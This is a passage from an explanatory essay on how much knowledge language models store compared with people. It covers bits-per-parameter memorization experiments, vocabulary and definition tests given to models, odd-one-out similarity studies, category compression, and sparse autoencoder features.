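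They also concluded that a well-trained 7-billion-parameter model could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. This is much less certain than the measurements because it relies on their belief that these sources, which they estimated at up to 20.5 billion words, contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. That would be under 0.7 bits per word, a figure nobody has measured with made-up facts.

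### Random strings and 3.6 bits

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings of tokens, which contain no knowledge of the world. The strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them.

Morris and colleagues measured memorization by how much a model helps compress its training data. For example, if each token is equally likely to be any of 2,048 possibilities, it takes 11 bits to record one. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half reduces this to 1 bit, so it has memorized 10 bits. They added up the memorized bits over all the data and repeated the experiment with larger datasets. The total rose until each model was full and then levelled off.

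The plateau was about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 for models trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 for those trained with 32-bit numbers. Doubling the bits in each number added only 9% to capacity, which is further evidence that hardware is a poor measure of what a model stores.

The two experiments measure different abilities, although Li calls the 3.6 a refinement of Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate. To reproduce a random string, a model only has to predict each token from the tokens before it. To learn a biography, it also has to learn English sentences and recognize when two differently worded ones describe the same person. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts, so parameters that a model used for language added nothing to its total. The training also differed. Each biographical fact appeared a fixed number of times, while the random strings were repeated until the models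 were full. One would therefore expect a lower number for biographies, and that number is the better one to compare with human knowledge.

On ordinary text, by contrast, models memorized individual passages until they approached capacity, then memorized less about each passage as they learned patterns that applied to many. Morris and colleagues call learning these patterns generalization and separate it from memorization. A model that can add two numbers may have memorized very few sums, but its ability still depends on information in its parameters. Neither 2 nor 3.6 bits per parameter measures everything a model has learned from real text.

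### Facts in real models

Researchers have tried to extend these results to real facts in two ways. One is to train models on a large database. As Li reports, Lu and colleagues found in 2024 that the number of facts a model can memorize grows in proportion to its size. They estimated that memorizing everything in Wikidata, a fact database related to Wikipedia, would take a model with about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

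If 100 passes are equivalent to 100 appearances of each fact, Allen-Zhu and Li's result implies that such a model could store a trillion bits. A founding year takes 9 bits, so the model could store 110 billion facts of that size, many more than Wikidata contains. Either a typical Wikidata fact takes much more than 9 bits, or models store real facts less efficiently than fictional biographies. Names and titles are probably part of the reason, since they have far more possible values than years, so they take more bits.

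The other approach is to test finished models. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, on facts such as a university's founding date and a little-known computer scientist's research topic. The answers are hard to deduce, so a model that answers correctly has probably stored the facts. The project grew out of an informal test in which Li asked new models about a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o correctly answered that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones.

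Li then compared scores with size for 93 models whose parameter counts are public, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The percentage of correct answers rose with the logarithm of size, so going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters improved a score about as much as going from 10 billion to 100 billion. A test score can therefore give a rough estimate of a secret parameter count. The 90% range runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times the estimate, and a model that refuses to answer questions will seem smaller than it is.

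Newer models didn't score higher than older ones of the same size, although they were much better at reasoning. This supports the idea that facts take up a certain amount of space in a model, whatever its other abilities. But it doesn't confirm the figure of 2 bits, because Li matched scores to parameter counts without measuring how many bits each model held. The test's 1,400 questions also sample only a tiny part of a large model's knowledge.

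### Fourteen times as much as a person?

With 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, or 14 times Landauer's estimate for an adult. A model with 500 million parameters would match the adult. Other training conditions give very different answers:

| Condition | Bits per parameter | Total for 7 billion parameters | Compared with a billion bits | Parameters needed to match a person |
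|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 25 billion | 25 times | 280 million |
| Biographies, 1,000 appearances (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 14 billion | 14 times | 500 million |
| Biographies, 100 appearances (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 1 | 7 billion | 7 times | 1 billion |
| Biographies, parameters stored as 4-bit numbers (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 0.7 | 4.9 billion | 4.9 times | 1.4 billion |
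| Biographies, 100 appearances, seven-eighths junk (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 0.05 | 350 million | 0.35 times | 20 billion |

The last row may be closer to real training in one respect, because most facts on the internet are rare and surrounded by unrelated text. But that text contains other facts that also count towards the model's stored knowledge, so it isn't really junk. The true total for a 7-billion-parameter model is probably somewhere between the extremes in the table, but no experiment has established where.

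The ratio of 14 compares the most a model can store with what people ordinarily remember. Allen-Zhu and Li repeated made-up facts until their models could hold no more, while the participants in Landauer's experiments saw material briefly and took a test. A fair comparison would require either the most a person could remember, which nobody has measured, or the amount an ordinary chatbot has learned from its training text.

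People and models also store different kinds of information. Landauer's estimate covers pictures and music as well as text, and he found the same rate for all of them. People take in most of their lifetime's information while doing things other than reading, so much of the billion bits must concern places, faces and events. A model trained only on text has no memory of seeing a kitchen or hearing a tune. If text-like knowledge were a tenth of what a person remembers, the model's advantage in such knowledge would be 140 times instead of 14. Landauer's 2002 estimate of 400 million bits for words would make it 35 times. Neither Landauer's total nor the 2 bits per parameter includes skills, such as riding a bicycle or writing a computer program.

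Mollica and Piantadosi's 12.5 million bits would fit in about 6 million parameters at 2 bits each. But a model of that size might not be able to use English as an adult does, because it needs parameters to process sentences as well as to store what words mean. Li divides a model's parameters into those for facts, those for procedures such as reasoning, and those for language, and only the facts take up a fixed number of bits.

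Bits are more useful for comparing how people and models acquire knowledge. At 2 bits per second, someone reading 300 words a minute retains 0.4 bits per word. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even if it were filled to 2 bits per parameter, it would have retained about 0.001 bits per token, several hundred times less than the reader retains per word. Part of the reason is that training text repeats the same facts, and a repeated fact adds nothing once the model has stored it. Still, if models store more than people do, it is because they are trained on far more text, since they retain less from each word.

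### Why bits can't be converted into concepts

To turn bits into a number of concepts, one has to assume how many bits each concept takes. Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess is 300 bits for the meaning of a word. Their lower bound, which assumes that people are born with all the concepts, comes to about 14 bits per word. Applying both to the totals for a person and a model gives these results:

| Assumed cost of a concept | Person with a billion bits | 7-billion-parameter model with 14 billion bits |
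|---|---|---|
| 300 bits | 3.3 million concepts | 47 million concepts |
| 14 bits | 71 million concepts | 1 billion concepts |

At 300 bits per concept, the model's total is close to the 34 million entries in Anthropic's largest dictionary. At 14 bits, it equals Amodei's figure of a billion concepts in "even a small model". Neither match is evidence for those figures, because one can get almost any total by choosing a suitable number of bits per concept.

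The results for people show that the calculation counts facts and memories as if they were concepts. At 300 bits each, the meanings of a 20-year-old's 42,000 lemmas take up 12.6 million bits, about 1% of Landauer's billion. Most of the rest is probably facts and memories that involve the same concepts.

The number of bits needed to store a new concept also varies. Someone who knows what a dog is can learn "Labrador" by adding a few details, while someone who has never seen an animal has much more to learn. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, the employer determined the city of work, so a model that knew the employer needed no extra bits for the city. Because existing knowledge reduces the bits that some new concepts need, the average per concept depends on what else a person or model knows.

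The ratio of 14 would apply to concepts only if people and models used the same number of bits per concept and the same share of their storage for concepts rather than facts. There is no good reason to expect either. A model might store the dates of thousands of battles and still have the same concept of a battle as a person who knows the dates of five.

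## Can people and models be given the same test?

Researchers can ask a person and a model to define the same word, or to pick the odd one out of the same three objects. Such tests don't require anyone to decide how many concepts either has, or how many bits a concept takes. But only some of them help to compare the sizes of the two inventories. A vocabulary test samples words from a list, so researchers can convert a score into a number of words known. A similarity test compares how people and models arrange the same set of concepts that researchers chose in advance, so it can't show which has more concepts.

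### Every word in a Spanish dictionary

A model can be tested on every word in a dictionary, which would take too long for a person. In *How Many Words Does ChatGPT Know?*, Martínez, Merino-Gómez and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT about each of the more than 90,000 words in the official Spanish dictionary. ChatGPT recognized about 80% of them, or roughly 72,000. The average Spanish speaker recognizes an estimated 30,000, so ChatGPT's vocabulary would be 2.4 times as large.

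That ratio is probably too high, because the test contained no made-up words to catch guessing. When the researchers asked for the meanings of 100 random words, ChatGPT got five wrong. It defined "lavacaras", which means "flatterer", as a basin for washing one's face, apparently working from the Spanish for "wash" and "faces".

Some of the same researchers then worked with Marc Brysbaert, who led the study that produced the figure of 42,000 lemmas. In *Establishing Vocabulary Tests as a Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Martínez, Conde and colleagues (2023) gave seven models a Spanish yes/no test that did include made-up words. The last column is corrected for guessing in the same way as Brysbaert's English test.

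| Model | Real words accepted | Made-up words accepted | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 17.9% | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 96.7% | 32.1% | 64.6% |
| Llama-13B | 96.7% | 39.3% | 57.4% |
| PaLM 2 | 100% | 53.6% | 46.4% |
| Llama-70B | 100% | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| Llama-7B | 96.7% | 92.9% | 3.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Mistral-7B accepted every item as a real word, so its perfect score on the real words doesn't show that it knew them. On a similar but easier English test, all seven models had corrected scores above 80%, and GPT-4 made no mistakes. The models probably did better in English because they were trained on far more of it. Only 0.13% of Llama's training text was Spanish.

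We can use GPT-3.5's error rate to make a rough correction to the dictionary result. If ChatGPT accepted made-up words at the same 32% rate in that test, subtracting 32 points from its 80% score leaves 48%, or about 43,000 words. But subtraction overcorrects, as it does for people, and the overcorrection is larger when guessing is this common. If the model guesses only on words it doesn't know, its true score would be (80 − 32) ÷ (100 − 32), or 71%, which is about 63,500 words. By these two estimates, ChatGPT would know 1.4 to 2.1 times as many Spanish words as an average speaker.

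### Definitions, and lists that run out

Asking for definitions is a stricter test. Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026), in *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*, had twelve open models define words sampled from an English dictionary of 42,052 entries. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, got 91.7% right, which implies it could define about 38,600 of the dictionary's words. If a 20-year-old can explain roughly 24,000 lemmas, as older definition tests suggest, the model can define 1.6 times as many. But the human and model tests used different word lists, and Llama 3.3 70B also graded the models' answers.

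As in the human tests, the length of the list limits the result. Qwen-3 4B has about a seventeenth as many parameters as Llama 3.3 70B but still defined 77% of the sample, which leaves the larger model little room to do better. The score therefore depends more on the dictionary than on the model.

The choice of list can also reverse the result. Bui and colleagues tested models on 1,851 words from a 1966 dictionary of the dialect of Mainz, Germany, and the best model scored 6.3%. An elderly native of Mainz would presumably beat every model they tested. But a model that fails to define "Bitzelwasser", one of the words on the list, can still have the concept of carbonated mineral water under another name.

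Standard intelligence tests have even lower ceilings. In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024) gave ten models the verbal part of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, which asks people to define words and explain how two things are alike. Most scored at or above the 98th percentile for people in their late twenties. A percentile ranks a model against people but doesn't show how many words it knows. A model at the top of the scale could know slightly more than the best human or ten times as much.

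A harder test didn't solve the problem. For *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues wrote 184 multiple-choice vocabulary questions, deliberately favouring rare words. The models did about as well on the rare words as on the common ones.

The amount of training text probably explains this. A word that occurs once in a billion words would appear more than 10,000 times in 15 trillion tokens, while someone who has heard and spoken 234 million words by age 20 has probably never come across it. Almost any word a test writer can find in a dictionary is common enough for a large model to have learned. Vocabulary tests can therefore show that a model knows at least one and a half to two times as many words as a person, but not how many more.

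Similar scores may also reflect different knowledge. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested small models on 429 rare words such as "pusillanimous", half of which appear less than about once in 4.6 million words. The models had been heavily compressed, which means each parameter was stored in fewer bits. The compressed models still wrote rare words that they could no longer define, so their vocabulary would look larger in a test of use than in a test of meaning.

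People can also draw on the form of a word they have never seen. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with people on two-choice questions about made-up Italian words. When every option was made up, the models agreed with people much less than fastText, a far simpler program that builds a word's meaning from its runs of letters. A person who accepts a word in a yes/no test may be relying partly on cues that a model doesn't use.

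### The odd one out among 1,854 objects

Similarity tests measure how concepts relate to one another. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used a list of 1,854 everyday objects. On each trial, a person or model is given three of them and picks the one least like the other two. The list allows about 1.06 billion triplets. Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million judgements from ChatGPT-3.5, which read descriptions of the objects, and the same number from Google's Gemini Pro Vision, which saw pictures. An earlier project had collected 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people, who also saw pictures.

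The third object provides a context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), which describes an early version of the human data, gives the example of a tomato and milk. Both are food, so they belong together if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine.

To summarize the judgements, an algorithm gives each object a weight of zero or more on each of a few dozen dimensions. The similarity s of two objects is the sum, over all dimensions, of one object's weight times the other's. For objects i, j and k, the predicted probability that k is the odd one out is

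P(k) = e^s(i,j) ÷ (e^s(i,j) + e^s(i,k) + e^s(j,k))

The algorithm adjusts the weights until these predictions best fit the actual choices. Suppose there are three dimensions, for food, drink and furniture. A tomato has weights (2, 0, 0), milk (1, 1.5, 0), wine (0.5, 2, 0) and a table (0, 0, 2). Tomato and milk have a similarity of 2, and each has a similarity of 0 with the table, so the table is the odd one out with a probability of 79%. Replacing the table with wine changes the answer, although the weights stay the same. Milk and wine have a similarity of 3.5, so the tomato becomes the odd one out with a probability of 77%.

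Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model:

| | People | Gemini Pro Vision | ChatGPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices predicted correctly from 66 dimensions (guessing: 33.3%) | 64.1% | 63.4% | 56.7% |
| Best possible accuracy, given inconsistent answers | 67.2% | 73.8% | 65.1% |
| Dimensions needed to describe one object | 7–13 | 2–10 | 3–8 |
| Dimensions that strongly match a human one | – | 42 | 31 |

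Du and colleagues chose 66 dimensions for the models because an earlier study had settled on 66 for people, so the matching counts don't show that people and models have equally many dimensions. Predictions stopped improving at about 60 dimensions for people and both models, which is better evidence of similar complexity, but only for these objects and this task.

People and both models had dimensions for animals, food and vehicles. Only people had dimensions for red, white, black and tubular things, while the models had separate dimensions for narrower groups such as vegetables, headwear and livestock. Du and colleagues point out that people can tell vegetables from other food, so the lack of a separate dimension doesn't show that a concept is missing.

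Some of the difference comes from what each system perceives. ChatGPT-3.5 worked only from text, and giving models descriptions of the individual pictures made their choices more like people's. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) used ratings of about 4,442 words and found that models trained without sensory experience resembled people on features unrelated to the senses or movement, but not on features that involve them.

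### Why a few dozen dimensions are enough

Objects share dimensions, so a dimension isn't a concept of one object. If the dimensions were 66 yes-or-no properties and every object had exactly three, there would be 45,760 possible combinations, more than the 42,000 lemmas an average 20-year-old knows. Real objects have more than three dimensions, with different weights on each, so the number of distinguishable combinations is far higher.

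Someone who learns what a kumquat is gains a concept but probably not a new dimension, since the existing dimensions for fruit, colour and size can already describe it. A person's vocabulary could double this way while the number of dimensions stayed the same. So 66 is much too small as a count of the things a mind can tell apart, and 42,000 may be much too large as a count of its building blocks.

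The number 66 isn't a fixed property of the human mind either. In 2020, Martin Hebart and colleagues found 49 dimensions for the same 1,854 objects, using 1.46 million human judgements. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) used three dimensions for 30 words, and these predicted people's choices with 75% accuracy, matching the level of agreement between people. Hebart's list contains only objects, so it leaves out concepts such as debt and unfairness. Covering more varied concepts would probably require more dimensions.

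The 30-word study also shows that one task can give an incomplete picture, because a model can resemble people more in one test than in another. The human participants organized the words in much the same way whether they listed properties or compared triplets, but the language models of the time organized them differently depending on the task.

Odd-one-out tests can't measure how many concepts a person or model has, because every participant gets the same 1,854 object concepts. People need 7 to 13 dimensions per object and ChatGPT-3.5 needs 3 to 8, which suggests that people compare objects in more ways. This is a difference in how concepts are organized, and a person with a very small vocabulary could show it too.

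### Do models compress more than people?

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested whether people and models draw category boundaries in the same places. They digitized ratings from three classic psychology studies, including two by Eleanor Rosch, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. They then used an algorithm to group the items based on numerical representations from more than 40 models, with as many groups as there were human categories.

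The models' groups matched the human categories with an average score of about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Model size made little difference. BERT-large, an early model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as well as or better than models 100 times larger.

The models did worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues checked whether a model's vector for "bird" was closer to its vector for "robin" than to its vector for "penguin". For most models, the correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2.

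Their main claim is that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do, at the cost of finer distinctions. They score any grouping with

L = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is the number of bits of information gained about an item's identity by learning its group. With eight items in two equal groups, for example, identifying an item takes 3 bits, and learning its group supplies 1 of them. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group, and β, which is set to 1, is the weight given to distortion. A lower L means a better balance between the two. The models' groups always had a lower L than the human categories.

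Shani and colleagues measured distortion for the human categories in the models' own space. The algorithm that made the models' groups is designed to minimize distortion in that space, so the human categories could hardly have had lower distortion.

For example, suppose a model places four animals on a line, with the robin at 0, the bat at 1, the penguin at 4 and the dog at 5. People group the robin with the penguin and the bat with the dog, which gives a distortion of 4 and an L of 5. The algorithm groups the robin with the bat and the penguin with the dog, which gives a distortion of 0.25 and an L of 1.25. On a line based on human judgements, with the robin at 0, the penguin at 1, the bat at 4 and the dog at 5, the two groupings would swap scores.

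The comparison shows that people's categories aren't the tightest groups in a model's space. Showing that people keep more distinctions than models do would take a second comparison in a space built from human judgements, such as the one defined by the dimensions from the odd-one-out task.

The result for typicality doesn't depend on this measure, but the procedure wasn't quite the same for people and models. People answered a question about robins, while the researchers calculated the models' answers from internal distances. Du and colleagues found that the choice of method can matter a great deal. For one vision-language model, similarities based on its answers correlated with human ones at 0.70, compared with 0.42 for similarities based on its internal distances. For Llama 3.1, the two methods gave nearly equal correlations, 0.51 and 0.49.

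Neither part of the study measures relative size, because the items and categories came from the human experiments. A model that also knew a million other categories would have got the same score.

### A shovel and a yellow shovel

If SAE features correspond to human concepts, they should match human categories better than the raw activations do. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this in August 2026 with Shani and colleagues' data. They recorded which features were active on each word and measured the similarity of two words as

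similarity = features active on both ÷ features active on either

If 50 features are active on "robin" and 50 on "bird", and 20 are active on both, the similarity is 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25.

This measure partly recovered human categories, but in many of the models and SAEs they tried, its best score was lower than that of plain vector similarity. The correlation with typicality was close to zero for most categories. Bolik and colleagues also confirmed that plain similarity predicts typicality poorly. The comparison doesn't include how strongly each feature is active, which may explain some of the SAEs' disadvantage.

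The researchers then changed the meaning of a phrase in small steps. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features active on "shovel" should stay active on "yellow shovel", and new ones for yellow should join them. In tests of 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each, between 20% and 60% of the noun's original features typically turned off, and the share grew as they added adjectives.

SAEs don't have to behave this way. When Bolik and colleagues built artificial activations from known features, large enough SAEs mostly kept the features of both parts. Some SAEs for real models allow only a fixed number of active features, so a new feature must displace an old one, but the losses also occurred in SAEs without that limit. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer, so the model may already have used them. Most of these had fallen to around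 zero on the noun, with no sign that the model was suppressing them.

Bolik and colleagues assumed, without testing this, that people's concept of a shovel stays the same. Barsalou found that people's descriptions of a category also vary between occasions, so some instability is compatible with having a concept. But instability is a problem for converting features into concepts by working out how many features a typical concept has, because the number for "shovel" changes with a single adjective.

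Human concept lists could also serve as a checklist for SAE features, much as the London boroughs did for Claude 3 Sonnet. This would help with comparing sizes, because it could show what share of everyday concepts a dictionary covers. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches about 65,000 features at each layer of Gemma 2 2B for 1,448 concepts such as "panda" and "breadsticks". The tool compares each concept with the features' automatic labels, and a search for "fox" kept finding features for Fox News. A reliable measure of coverage would have to check which texts activate each feature as well as its label.
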